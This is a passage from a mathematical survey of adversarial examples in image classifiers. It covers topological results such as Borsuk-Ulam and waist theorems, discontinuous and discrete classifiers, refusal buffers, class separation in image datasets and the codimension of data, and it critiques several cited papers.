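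Akopyan and Karasev (2018), in *Gromov's Waist of Non-Radial Gaussian Measures and Radial Non-Gaussian Measures*, note that it is generally unclear which value has the large level set, but they prove that zero does for odd maps. The symmetric networks in section 4 have odd activations and no constant terms, so their score differences form an odd map, and all the labels tie where that map is zero. The Borsuk-Ulam theorem guarantees that such a network with ten labels has a ten-way tie somewhere on S^3071. The waist theorem implies that at least half of the sphere is within about 0.05 radians of a ten-way tie, and about 99.97 per cent is within 0.1.

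The typical distance to the equatorial sphere in the comparison grows with the number of labels, from about 0.18 radians with 100 labels to about 0.61 with 1,000. Also, a label can take part in a tie without winning anywhere nearby. For example, with the odd scores 2x_1, x_1 and −x_1, all three labels tie wherever x_1 = 0, but label 2 never has the highest score on its own, so an attacker near this tie can choose only between labels 1 and 3.

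The theorem in this exact form also depends on the shape of the input space. Akopyan and Karasev extend it to Gaussian distributions that are wider in some directions than others. But for inputs spread evenly through a solid ball, they show that it fails for every m from 2 up to one less than the dimension, because the level set that works for large ε can be too small for small ε. Huo, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Waist Inequality and a Hurewicz-Type Theorem for Mean Dimension*, prove a version for any shape built from finitely many triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, with limits on the dimensions involved. This version measures a level set by the number of small sets needed to cover it. Its constants are probably not the best possible, and which level set is large may depend on the scale.

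## Discontinuous scores and discrete inputs: what they change

Some classifiers, such as decision trees, compare input values with fixed thresholds, so their scores can jump when a value crosses a threshold. Suppose label A scores 1 on the upper half of the circle and −1 on the lower half, and label B scores 0 everywhere. The label changes at the same two points as with the continuous score x_2 in section 1, but the scores never tie.

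Jumps like this undermine the results in sections 3 to 5 about ties and equal scores. They leave the results about regions intact.

| Conclusion | If scores can jump |
|---|---|
| A classifier with two labels on a connected space has a boundary | Still holds |
| Labels tie at the boundary | Can fail |
| If three labels follow one another around a loop, their regions meet inside it | Still holds |
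| If three labels follow one another around a loop, their scores tie inside it | Can fail |
| With at most n + 1 labels, some opposite inputs on S^n have equal class probabilities | Can fail |
| With at most n + 1 labels, some closed region on S^n contains opposite inputs | Still holds |
| On a high-dimensional sphere, most inputs lie near the boundary unless one label covers almost everything | Still holds |
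| Some level set of the score differences has large neighbourhoods (the waist theorem) | Can fail |

Discontinuous scores have no Lipschitz constant, so a large lead for one label no longer guarantees that the input is far from the decision boundary. To adapt an earlier theorem about robustness and model size to discontinuous classifiers, *The Price of Robustness* (2026) therefore replaces the Lipschitz constant with a measure of how stable the labels are.

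### How far an odd function has to jump

The Borsuk-Ulam theorem rules out a continuous odd map from S^n to S^(n−1). Dubins and Schwarz (1981), in *Equidiscontinuity of Borsuk-Ulam Functions*, worked out how discontinuous an odd map between these spheres has to be. They measure this by the *modulus of discontinuity*, which is zero for a continuous function and otherwise the size of the largest jump. Formally, it is the smallest number d such that, for every e > d, each input has a neighbourhood on which the function's values are all within e of each other.

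They prove that every odd function from S^n to S^(n−1) has a modulus of at least √(2 + 2/n) in straight-line distance, or arccos(−1/n) as an angle. For functions from S^2 to the circle, the minimum is √3, or 120 degrees. The minimum angle falls towards 90 degrees as n grows but always stays above it.

The case of S^2 uses the winding number from section 3:

1. Divide the upper half of S^2 into small triangles, placed so that the corners on the equator form opposite pairs. Keep the function's values at the corners and fill in each triangle by linear interpolation. This gives a continuous map F from the half-sphere to the plane.
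2. On the equator F is odd. If it is never zero there, its direction makes an odd number of turns, so its winding number is not zero. Either way, F is zero somewhere on the half-sphere.
3. In the triangle where F is zero, the three corner values are points on the circle, and the centre of the circle is a weighted average of them. Two of these points must then be at least 120 degrees apart.
4. The triangles can be as small as we like, so such pairs accumulate at some input, and the function jumps by at least 120 degrees there.

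Dubins and Schwarz also construct a function that achieves the minimum. They choose three evenly spaced points on the equator, send each input in the upper half to the nearest of them, and send each input in the lower half to the nearest of the three opposite points. Inputs on the equator stay where they are.

Discontinuity can keep a classifier's scores away from a tie, but small jumps can keep them only a small distance away. Take three labels on S^2 with odd scores, and let F now be the arrow that section 3 built from the centred scores, which is zero only at a three-way tie. If F is at least m long everywhere, its direction is an odd function from S^2 to the circle, so the direction jumps by at least 120 degrees somewhere, and F jumps by at least √3·m there. Rounding in computer arithmetic makes scores discontinuous, but if the rounded F is still odd and jumps by at most a millionth,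 it comes within a millionth of zero somewhere.

The same reasoning gives a version of the Borsuk-Ulam theorem for functions with jumps. If a function f from S^n to R^n never jumps by more than δ, then f(x) − f(−x) is odd and jumps by at most 2δ, so f takes values less than √2·δ apart at some pair of opposite points. *An optimal Brouwer's fixed point theorem for discontinuous functions* (2025) describes a similar result by Klee for maps from a compact convex set to itself. A continuous map has a fixed point, and if a map has jumps of at most ε, then for every ε′ > ε it moves some point by less than ε′.

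Adams, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Hausdorff distances, Borsuk-Ulam theorems, and Vietoris-Rips complexes*, extend the minimum jump to larger drops in dimension. They build a larger space from the target sphere by joining points that are less than a chosen distance apart. A function whose jumps are smaller than that distance then gives a continuous map into this space, so topological theorems apply. For odd functions to the circle, the minimum jump is 120 degrees from S^2 or S^3, 144 degrees from S^4 or S^5, and 179.94 degrees from S^3071. A symmetric network with three labels on S^3071 can therefore avoid a three-way tie only if the direction of F almost reverses somewhere.

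### Whether continuity prevents robust classification

Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023), in *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, argue that continuity causes adversarial examples. They think the best robust classifier may be discontinuous, in which case a continuous network can only approximate it badly. They recommend training different networks for different regions of the input space.

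There is a simple obstacle to this view. Suppose any classifier at all, continuous or not, divides a sphere into regions A and B. Let d(x, A) be the distance from x to the nearest point of A, and use

d(x, B) − d(x, A)

as the new score, with a positive score meaning A. This score is continuous with Lipschitz constant 1. Its size is the distance from x to the boundary, so it gives every input off the boundary its original label. With more than two labels, each label's score can be the distance to the nearest input that has a different label.

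A continuous classifier can match anything a discontinuous one achieves away from its boundary, including its robustness. The exceptions are labellings whose boundary is not thin. For example, if the label depends on whether x_1 is rational, every input is on the boundary and no continuous score can reproduce the labels. But such a classifier would be useless against an attacker, because an arbitrarily small change to any input can change its label.

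The theorem of Barati and colleagues concerns inputs with complex coordinates. A function of such inputs is *holomorphic* if it has a complex derivative, which is a much stricter requirement than having a real one. Their input space is a *domain of holomorphy*, an open set on which some holomorphic function is defined that cannot be extended beyond it. They assume that M is the boundary of an accurate classifier and that, near each point of M, the boundary is the set where some holomorphic function is zero. They claim that an accurate continuous classifier with boundary M exists if and only if a single holomorphic function on the whole domain is zero exactly on M. If the domain has holes, such a function may not exist.

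The zero set of a holomorphic function is too thin to separate two labels. For example, the function z on the complex plane is zero only at the origin, and removing one point from a plane leaves it connected. A decision boundary has one real dimension fewer than the space around it, but the zero set of a holomorphic function generally has two fewer. A continuous real score that is zero only on such a set therefore has the same sign everywhere else.

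Barati and colleagues' proof also fails, because it divides each local holomorphic function by the continuous score and assumes the quotient is continuous and never zero. If the function is z and the score is |z|, the quotient z/|z| has length 1 but points in a different direction on each side of the origin, so it has no limit there. They also cite a known example in which no continuous function is zero on M and nowhere else. As they state it, this cannot be right, because the distance to M is such a function whenever M is closed. The obstruction in complex analysis applies to complex-valued functions that must also match the local functions around M.

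Holes in the input space matter for real inputs, but they restrict continuous and discontinuous classifiers equally. Consider a flat ring with a single cut from its inner edge to its outer edge. No continuous score can change sign at the cut and nowhere else, because a path around the ring connects the two sides of the cut without crossing it. For the same reason, no discontinuous classifier can have this cut as its whole boundary, with A on one side and B on the other. A second cut divides the ring into two pieces, and the signed distance to the cuts is a continuous score that separates them. The cube of all images has no holes, so this restriction does not apply to it.

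### The experiment with two networks

Barati and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show what happens with real data, so they also ran an experiment. They used four sets of small greyscale images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) and the digits from EMNIST. They trained a classifier on ordinary images and added an extra label with a constant score, which the classifier chose when no other label scored higher. They then attacked the classifier, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and kept the adversarial examples that were given the extra label.

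They trained one classifier on the ordinary images, one on the adversarial images with their correct labels, and one on both. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on new images.

| Training images | MNIST, adversarial | MNIST, ordinary | Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 89.0% | 0.0% | 75.5% |
| Adversarial | 90.0% | 30.2% | 75.2% | 36.1% |
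| Both | 88.0% | 88.6% | 74.1% | 72.8% |

A system that sends each image to the appropriate specialist would be slightly more accurate than the classifier trained on both adversarial and ordinary images. On MNIST, the gain would be 2 points for adversarial images and 0.4 points for ordinary ones. On Fashion-MNIST, it would be 1.1 and 2.7 points, respectively. Barati and colleagues attribute the gap to the single classifier's continuity, because the switch between specialists is discontinuous.

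But a continuous switch can do the same job. Let E be the set of ordinary images and H the set of adversarial ones. Barati and colleagues need these sets to be separate, so suppose there is a gap between them. The weight

w(x) = d(x, H) / (d(x, E) + d(x, H))

is continuous, equals 1 on E and equals 0 on H. If h and f are the scores of the two specialists, then w·h + (1 − w)·f is also continuous and gives exactly the same answers on both sets as the discontinuous switch. The gap in accuracy must come from something else, perhaps from the fact that the switching system has two classifiers and knows which kind of image it has received.

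Barati and colleagues also repeated the comparison with ordinary neural networks and tested whether the single network had a higher loss. The test statistics ranged from 5.2 to 10.8 on the four datasets, far above the 2.54 needed for significance at the 1 per cent level. As a control, they used a task with a continuous target, where continuity should do no harm. The statistics there ranged from 1.41 to 2.43, below the threshold. At the more common 5 per cent level, however, the threshold would be about 1.73, and the control results on MNIST (2.10) and EMNIST (2.43) would be significant. This suggests that a single network may do somewhat worse even when continuity cannot be the reason.

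Their *continuity bias*, defined as the lowest worst-case loss that any continuous score can achieve, has a related problem. A positive value does not show that a classifier makes mistakes. With the usual logistic loss, the continuity bias is at least ln 2 (about 0.69) for every labelling with two labels on a connected space, because a continuous score takes nearly the same value just either side of a boundary point and so cannot have a low loss on both sides. This includes the circle in section 1, where the score x_2 gives the right label everywhere off the boundary.

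On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the classifier reached only 25 per cent accuracy and the attack found no adversarial examples, so Barati and colleagues make no claim about this dataset. They also write that whether the best robust classifier is continuous remains open.

### Whether a change of dimension causes near-jumps

*Adversarial Examples from Dimensional Invariance* (Badger, 2023) accepts that neural networks are continuous but argues that training makes them imitate discontinuous functions. Badger calls a trained network "approximately bijective" because it gives each image in its dataset a different output. A bijective function pairs each input with its own output and uses every output. No continuous bijection exists between Euclidean spaces of different dimensions, so a network with many inputs and few outputs should have near-discontinuities, which he identifies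 with adversarial examples.

The argument fails at the step from a dataset to a whole space. A continuous function can easily give different values to finitely many images. For example, a weighted sum of the pixel values does so for almost any choice of weights, and its Lipschitz constant can be 1. The theorem about dimension applies only to functions that keep all possible inputs apart, and a classifier has no need to do that. (Badger's stronger claim, that a bijection from a plane to a line is discontinuous everywhere, also fails in general. We can divide a disc into ever smaller rings around its centre and send each ring to its own interval of distances from 0, one point to one number. If the centre goes to 0, this function is continuous there.)

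Even if a function is one-to-one, meaning that different inputs get different values, its jumps can be tiny. Adams, Frick and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying discontinuity* that shrinking all the outputs into an arbitrarily small region shrinks the jumps too. They therefore measure how abruptly the direction of the line from f(x) to f(y) changes when x and y move slightly. For every one-to-one function from S^2 to the plane, this direction jumps by at least 120 degrees for some pair of inputs. The result is a correct version of Badger's intuition, but it still requires every point on the sphere to be an input, and it sets no minimum on the change in a score.

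Badger also measured how many times further a network's output moves after a small adversarial step in the input than after a random one. In autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input, this ratio was larger when the narrowest layer was narrower. But a large ratio doesn't require anything like a jump. If the output is one of 784 input values, a step that changes only that value moves the output about 28 times as far as a typical random step of the same length, however small the step is.

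A ratio that keeps growing as the steps shrink would be better evidence, and Badger found one in the trained image generator of a generative adversarial network. The same generator showed very little of this growth before training, although its layers had the same widths. Badger concludes that the training method was responsible, which counts against dimension as the main cause.

### Images on a grid

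Computers store images with a limited number of brightness levels. With 8 bits, each of the 3,072 values in a colour image from section 1 has 256 possible levels. Each image is therefore an isolated point, like the prompts in Bhatt and colleagues' work, so every function on these images is continuous.

Discrete inputs remove a difficulty that exists for inputs with unlimited precision. Zhou and colleagues note that, in one standard theory of computing with real numbers, every computable function is continuous, so a classifier that gives each input exactly one label is computable only if it gives every input the same label. Near a boundary, a program might have to read digits of the input forever, but it can always finish if there are only finitely many possible images.

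Discrete inputs hardly change the attacker's problem. Changing one value at a time can turn any image into any other, so if a classifier uses two labels, some pair of images that differ in a single value must have different labels. To find how many images are close to another label, we again need an isoperimetric inequality.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove such a bound for images with N values in total. Consider any label that covers at least one image and at most half of all possible images. For every c > 0, fewer than a share 2·exp(−2c²) of the images with this label keep it under every change to at most 2 + c·√N values. Their proof is similar to the argument for spheres in section 5:

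1. Join two images by an edge if they differ in exactly one value. The number of edges on the shortest path between two images is then the number of values in which they differ.
2. Let R be the set of images with the label, and let S be the images in R that keep the label under all the allowed changes. Every image within 2 + c·√N steps of S is then in R.
3. By an isoperimetric inequality for this kind of graph, the images within that many steps of S number more than exp(2c²)/2 times as many as S. Since they all fit inside R, S must be less than 2·exp(−2c²) of R.

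For N = 3,072, an attacker can change the label of more than 99 per cent of the images in R by changing at most 92 values, or 3 per cent of them. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, 633 of the 150,528 values are enough, or 0.4 per cent. The attacker may have to change each of these values completely, so the changes could be visible as coloured specks.

The general bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. Dai and Gifford consider a classifier that adds up all the values and outputs one label if the total is less than half its maximum and another label otherwise. For N = 3,072, their guarantee implies that at least half the images with the first label are safe against changes to any 4 values. Their general bound implies that if a label covers at most half of all images, fewer than half the images with that label are safe against changes to any 48 values.

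Bit depth matters when we measure a change by its Euclidean length. For N = 3,072, the table gives a length that is enough to change the label of more than 99 per cent of the images in R. Each row uses the better of Dai and Gifford's two bounds.

| Bits per value | Sufficient Euclidean length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 3.7 |
| No limit | 3.3 |

More bits per value let the attacker spread a change more thinly. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the total brightness by 16. With one bit, the attacker must switch 16 values from 0 to 1, a change of length 4. With unlimited precision, the attacker can raise all 3,072 values by about 0.005 each, a change of length 0.29. The sufficient length then does not depend on the number of pixels, as in the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. At 8 bits it still grows, from 3.7 for N = 3,072 to about 6.3 for N = 150,528.

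Dai and Gifford need no assumption about the density of the data, but only because they count all the images in a region equally. The "cat" region contains every array of pixels that the classifier labels a cat, and most of these may look like noise. Photographs of cats are a vanishingly small share of the region, so all of them could be among the 1 per cent of images that the bound does not cover. We would again need a density bound to draw conclusions about photographs.

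### Classifiers that may refuse to answer

A classifier can also separate two labels, A and B, by refusing to answer on inputs between them. If every path from A to B crosses a buffer of width w, no step shorter than w can turn A into B. But refusal is also an output, so the connectedness argument still applies. A shares a boundary with the buffer, and an attacker can force a refusal on inputs near that boundary.

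If the data fill a high-dimensional sphere, the buffer leaves many inputs unlabelled. Suppose a classifier on S^3071 gives label A above latitude 0.01, label B below latitude −0.01, and no label in between. About 42 per cent of evenly spread inputs get no label, and a step of 0.05 radians can still move 99.8 per cent of A's inputs into the buffer. A wider buffer leaves little room for at least one class. By the isoperimetric inequality, if two regions of this sphere are 0.1 radians apart, the smaller one holds at most about 0.3 per cent of it. A buffer avoids these problems only where the data leave a gap between the classes, as in section 7.

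Dai and Gifford apply their bound to a person who labels images on a screen and may leave some unlabelled. If the person leaves at least half of all possible images unlabelled because they look like static, a small change can turn most labelled images into unlabelled ones. They infer that a computer vision system that matches human vision should not be robust to every small change. They compare such changes to line drawings, which alter few pixels but add a recognisable object. But the bound again describes a typical labelled image among all possible images, which may be mostly static with a pattern just clear enough to name. A small change can destroy such a pattern even if human vision is robust on ordinary photographs.

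Spotting an attack may seem easier than finding the right label despite it. In principle the two tasks are closely related. Suppose a system answers correctly on an original input x, and on every input within ε of x it either answers correctly or refuses. We can turn it into a classifier that never refuses and is correct on every input within ε/2 of x:

1. Given an altered input x', search all inputs within ε/2 of x' for one that the system does not refuse.
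2. The search succeeds, because x is within ε/2 of x' and the system answers on x.
3. Whatever input the search finds is within ε of x, so the system's answer there is correct. Use this answer for x'.

The search may take impractically long, so detection can still be easier for a real system. But if no classifier can be robust at distance ε/2 on some task, no combination of a classifier and a detector can be robust at distance ε. The volume theorems therefore also limit detectors, at twice the distance.

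Barati and colleagues' extra label works as a detector of this kind. On MNIST, about 91 per cent of the images it flagged were adversarial, but it detected only about 41 per cent of the adversarial images. On four attacks not used in training, it detected 25 to 62 per cent of the adversarial examples, and the specialist correctly labelled 51 to 86 per cent of those detected. Multiplying the two rates for each attack gives the share that the system both detected and labelled correctly, which was only 22 to 34 per cent. These attacks targeted only the original classifier, and Barati and colleagues warn that an attacker with access to both classifiers could evade both.

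Whether a forced refusal counts as a successful attack depends on what happens after the refusal. If a person reviews the refused inputs, the attacker gains little from one refusal but could overwhelm the reviewers with thousands. If a vehicle brakes whenever its classifier refuses, an attacker can stop the vehicle by forcing a refusal.

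## Robust classifiers that exist: data that fill only part of the space

The volume theorems in section 5 assume that each class spreads over a substantial part of the sphere. If the data leave a gap between the classes, the decision boundary of a continuous score can lie near the middle of the gap, where no input occurs. The boundary still exists because the sphere is connected, but an attacker has to move an input across about half the gap to reach it.

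### A score built from distances

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, turn this idea into a general construction. They call a set of classes *r-separated* if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Suppose there are two classes, with supports P and N. Let d(x, P) be the distance from x to the nearest point of P, and use the score

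f(x) = (d(x, N) − d(x, P)) / (2r),

where a positive score means class P. Section 6 used a similar signed distance to copy an existing classifier. Here the distances run to the data, so no classifier is needed to start with. The score is robust for the following reasons:

1. Moving x by a distance t changes each of the two distances by at most t, so f changes by at most t/r. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1/r.
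2. If x is in P, then d(x, P) = 0 and d(x, N) is at least 2r, so f(x) is at least 1. If x is in N, f(x) is at most −1.
3. By the guarantee in section 1, no input closer to x than 1 ÷ (1/r) = r has a different label.

The classifier labels all the data correctly, and no change to a data point smaller than r alters its answer. With more than two classes, each class's score is the distance to that class's support divided by r, and the classifier picks the class with the lowest score. At every data point, the correct class's score is then at least 2 lower than any other, and again no change smaller than r alters the answer.

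If two inputs from different classes are exactly 2r apart, no classifier can be robust at both beyond radius r, because the point halfway between them can have only one label. The construction works for angles as well as Euclidean distance. It doesn't conflict with the theorems in sections 3 and 4, because labels may still have to meet at some point, but every such point is at least r from the data.

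### Two caps on S^3071

One example spreads the data evenly over the points of S^3071 with |x_1| ≥ 0.1 and labels each point by the sign of x_1. The data fill two caps around opposite points, separated by an empty band about 0.2 radians wide. If one label has score x_1 and the other has score 0, the boundary is the equator, and every data point is at least arcsin(0.1), or 0.1002 radians, from it. Yang and colleagues' score has the same boundary. For the image of length 27.7 in section 1, this angle corresponds to a perturbation of length 2.8, more than five times as long as the perturbation in that example.

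Although the removed band is narrow, the two remaining caps together hold only about 3 parts in 100 million of the sphere in this dimension. Each class therefore has a density bound of about 7 × 10^7. At ε = 0.1, Shafahi and colleagues' theorem then gives a lower bound of 1 − 9.7 on the share of each class that is misclassified or vulnerable. This bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

The theorem becomes informative again at about 0.107 radians. At 0.11 radians, it implies that any classifier misclassifies or leaves vulnerable at least about 60 per cent of some class. So no classifier can be much more robust on these data than the score x_1. That score leaves about 96 per cent of the data vulnerable at 0.11 radians, because nearly all of a high-dimensional cap lies close to its edge.

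This classifier is robust because of the gap between the classes, not because the data have small volume. Suppose we instead keep the points with |x_2| ≥ 0.1 but still label them by the sign of x_1. The density bounds are the same, so the theorem is just as uninformative at 0.1 radians. But the true labels now change in the middle of each cap, and more than 99.99 per cent of the data lie within 0.1 radians of that change. An uninformative bound therefore doesn't show that a classifier is robust.

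### The gaps in image datasets

Yang and colleagues also measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes). They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the smallest distance between two training images with different labels, both for the original labels and for labels assigned at random.

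| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance, real labels | Half of that distance | Smallest distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.000 |

Half the distance exceeds the usual attack size in every row, so the construction gives a classifier that is accurate and robust on all these images. For the last two datasets, they first set aside a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. They conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict in image classification.

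The measurements are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem. Any finite set of distinct images has some minimum distance between them, and adding images can shrink that distance but never increase it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples rather than the supports of the distributions, but argue that close pairs must be rare if none turn up in the test set.

The random labels are a more serious problem. On CIFAR-10, half the distance with random labels is 0.0625, twice the usual attack size, even though there is nothing to learn from such labels. The average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label is also almost the same with real labels (0.479) as with random ones (0.476). So the separation on CIFAR-10 largely reflects how far apart any two photographs are. On MNIST, though, the real classes are much better separated than random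 groups.

These distances are also a poor guide to the angles between images. Two images of length 27.7 that differ only in one pixel, by 0.212, are less than 0.01 radians apart. Real photographs usually differ in many pixels, so the angles are probably much larger. But scaling to unit length could bring two classes together if they differ mainly in brightness.

### How much volume a robust classifier allows

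Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask what the existence of a robust classifier implies about the data. Their inputs fill a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and no data point is within ε of its surface. Suppose some classifier is right on a share of at least 1 − δ of the data, even after any change of up to ε. Then at least one class has a share of at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set whose volume is at most exp(−nε) times that of the class's decision region:

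1. At least one class must do as well as the average, so the classifier is robustly right on at least 1 − δ of that class. Let A be the region with its label.
2. The robust inputs lie in the set of points whose whole ε-neighbourhood is inside A. Call this set the core of A.
3. Adding a ball of radius ε to every point of the core gives a set that still fits inside A. By the Brunn-Minkowski inequality, which bounds the volume of such sums from below, the core has at most (1 − ε)^n times the volume of A.
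4. This is at most exp(−nε) times the volume of A.

For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the core has less than one part in 10^140 of the volume of its region. But most of this concentration comes from the setting, before anyone chooses a classifier. Data that stay at least ε from the surface lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has only (1 − ε)^n of the full volume, so data spread evenly over that smaller ball already count as highly concentrated. The theorem only replaces the volume of the whole ball with the volume of one region.

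The requirement is more informative on the sphere, which has no edge to stay away from. If a label covers at most half of S^3071, the inputs with that label that are safe from every change of up to 0.1 radians fill at most 15 billionths of the sphere, by the bound in section 5. Each of the two caps in the example fills about 14 billionths, which is close to the maximum.

A classifier on the cube of images can be robust even if the data aren't confined to a tiny volume. With the classifier from section 5 that uses only the first pixel, the data can fill the 94 per cent of the cube that is safe when every pixel may change by 0.03. This doesn't contradict the result of Pal and colleagues, because that result is for data that must stay away from the edge of the space, and these data reach the faces of the cube.

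Pal and colleagues also note an exception for unbalanced classes. If 95 per cent of the images show dogs and 5 per cent show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" is robustly correct on 95 per cent of the images, however widely they are spread.

The converse needs a stronger condition, because two classes could occupy the same tiny set. Pal and colleagues require each class k to have a set S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of the class, and at most a share γ of each class to lie within 2ε of any other class's set. Some classifier is then robustly correct on at least 1 − δ − γ of the data. It gives label k to inputs within ε of S_k, except those also within ε of another class's set. The proof does not use volume. When δ and γ are zero, the condition is essentially the separation that Yang and colleagues assume.

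The shares δ and γ allow the classes to overlap a little. In one example, the two classes are thin slabs in a cube with sides of length 2. One slab is around x_1 = 0 and the other is around x_2 = 0, so they cross. If the slabs are 0.001 thick and ε = 0.03, only inputs near the crossing are at risk, and the classifier is robustly right on about 94 per cent of the data, whatever the cube's dimension.

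Their example on the sphere has no gap between the classes. Class 1 lies within 0.1 radians of a point P, and its density rises so steeply towards P that all angles from 0 to 0.1 are equally likely. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 has no upper limit, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee for this class at any ε. But a classifier with its boundary at 0.1 radians is only moderately robust. Half of class 1 is vulnerable at ε = 0.05, and all of it is at ε = 0.1.

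The appendix gives a more robust version, in which class 2 lies within π/2 of the opposite point −P and also concentrates towards its centre. The supports of the two classes are then 1.47 radians apart, and a boundary halfway between them is 0.74 radians from the nearest data points. This works in any dimension, so a high-dimensional sphere does not by itself force robustness to be small.

### Low-dimensional data in a large space

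Concentration along the data is weaker on a surface with few dimensions. Suppose the data fill S^50, the part of S^3071 where all but the first 51 coordinates are zero, and the label is the sign of x_1. About 52 per cent of the data then lie within 0.1 radians of the true boundary, compared with nearly all if the data filled S^3071.

But an attacker can also change the other 3,021 coordinates. This gives no advantage against the score x_1, because the shortest way to its boundary stays on S^50. Now consider the score

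x_1 + 0.2·(x_52 + x_53 + … + x_3072).

It equals x_1 on all the data, so it gives the same correct labels there. Each extra weight is a fifth of the weight on x_1, but together they form a vector of length 11. This tilts the boundary so far that every data point is within 0.091 radians of it. With only 100 extra coordinates, the farthest data point would be 0.46 radians away.

Ordinary training does little to remove these weights, because the coordinates they multiply are always zero in the data. If we extend the true label to the whole sphere using the sign of x_1, the nearby label changes are mistakes, as in the example on S^2 in section 1.

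Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, define the *codimension* of data as d − k, where k is the dimension of the data and d is the dimension of the input space. To withstand changes of up to ε, a classifier must be right on every input within ε of the data. These inputs form a *tube* that has d dimensions even if the data form only a curve. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that networks learn to classify the data correctly but get much of the tube wrong.

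A common defence, *adversarial training*, trains a network to classify altered versions of its training examples correctly. In effect, it teaches the right label within balls of radius ε around those examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that these balls can cover very little of the tube. If the data fill a flat square in the space of 3,072 pixel values, and the training examples lie on a grid fine enough for the balls to cover the whole square, the balls still cover at most about 0.1 per cent of the tube. For a ten-dimensional cube of data, they cover at most about 4 parts in 10^12.

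The balls cover so little because almost all of the tube is near its outer edge. In the square example, half of the tube lies more than 0.9997ε from the data. A ball around a training example reaches a point that far out only if the example is within about 0.02ε of the data point nearest to that location. The result implies only that training on the balls doesn't guarantee the right label in the rest of the tube; a network may still label points there correctly.

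A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, handles codimension better. When an input leaves a flat piece of data at a right angle, its squared distance to every example on that piece grows by the same amount, so the closest example on the piece stays the same. For two parallel flat pieces of dimension k, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a method with guarantees only inside the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as nearest neighbour does, or about 34 million times as many for k = 50. Nearest-neighbour scores are continuous, so continuity does not explain this difference. But the number of examples that a nearest-neighbour classifier needs also grows exponentially with k.

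*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reviews several earlier works that place adversarial examples off the data surface. One treats adversarial examples on the surface as ordinary errors of generalisation. This view supports the defence in section 5, which replaces each input with the nearest image a generator can produce.

This defence may fail if its generator is continuous and draws its random inputs from fewer clusters than the data have separate pieces. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) proves that the high-density regions of such a generator's output cannot have the same number of pieces as the data. With a single cluster and two separate classes, for instance, the generator also produces images in the gap between the classes. The defence may then move an altered input into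 the gap, where the label changes. A generator that starts from enough clusters avoids this obstacle.

Recent experiments suggest that the dimension of the input space matters even when the data fill very little of it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) used datasets designed to isolate the effect of image resolution. The images of each class are so localised that they violate the assumptions of the volume theorems, yet adversarial examples became easier to make as resolution rose. In one comparison, the average squared change per pixel used to make them fell from 6.67 × 10^−4 at a resolution of 64 to 4.32 × 10^−5 at 400. If the typical pixel value stays the same, the angle between the original and altered images falls to about a quarter of its value at 64.

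Higher resolution adds input dimensions but probably few dimensions to the data, so the extra vulnerability at higher resolution fits the codimension argument. It is avoidable, though, if the low-resolution images are averages of the high-resolution ones. A classifier could then average neighbouring pixels and apply the low-resolution classifier to the result. Averaging never increases the mean squared size of a change, so an attacker would need at least as large a change per pixel as at low resolution. The extra vulnerability therefore comes from the trained networks rather than the task.

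*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures a third dimension besides those of the input space and the data, that of a network's "perceptual manifold", which is roughly the set of inputs the network assigns to a class. It reports that this dimension tends to be lower in more robust networks. Training can change this dimension but not that of the input space. If the scores are continuous, the inputs for which one label scores above all others form an open set with the full dimension of the space, so the measure must describe how widely the set extends in different directions. The correlation doesn't show whether the lower dimension makes the networks robust or results from their robustness.

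### When training misses the robust classifier

In the example with two caps, a robust classifier is easy to learn. We can add up the training examples with positive labels, subtract those with negative labels, and use the result as the direction of a linear score. With 100 examples, this score classifies practically all new inputs correctly, and a typical input is about 0.074 radians from the boundary. With 10,000 examples, the typical distance is about 0.103 radians, nearly the largest possible.

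Even when robust classifiers exist, learning the most robust one takes more examples than learning an accurate one. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives a general reason. Many linear classifiers may separate two classes perfectly, but if the gap between the classes is exactly 2r wide, only one of them is robust to perturbations of size up to r. A learner needs examples close to the edge of the gap to find that classifier, and the number of examples it needs grows with the dimension.

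Real networks fall much further short. Under attack, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 correctly classified about 93 per cent of the training images but only 44 per cent of the test images. They attribute such differences to current training methods. To show that standard networks can represent a robust classifier, they also trained networks with access to the test images. These networks correctly classified at least 99.9 per cent of the attacked test images in MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10.

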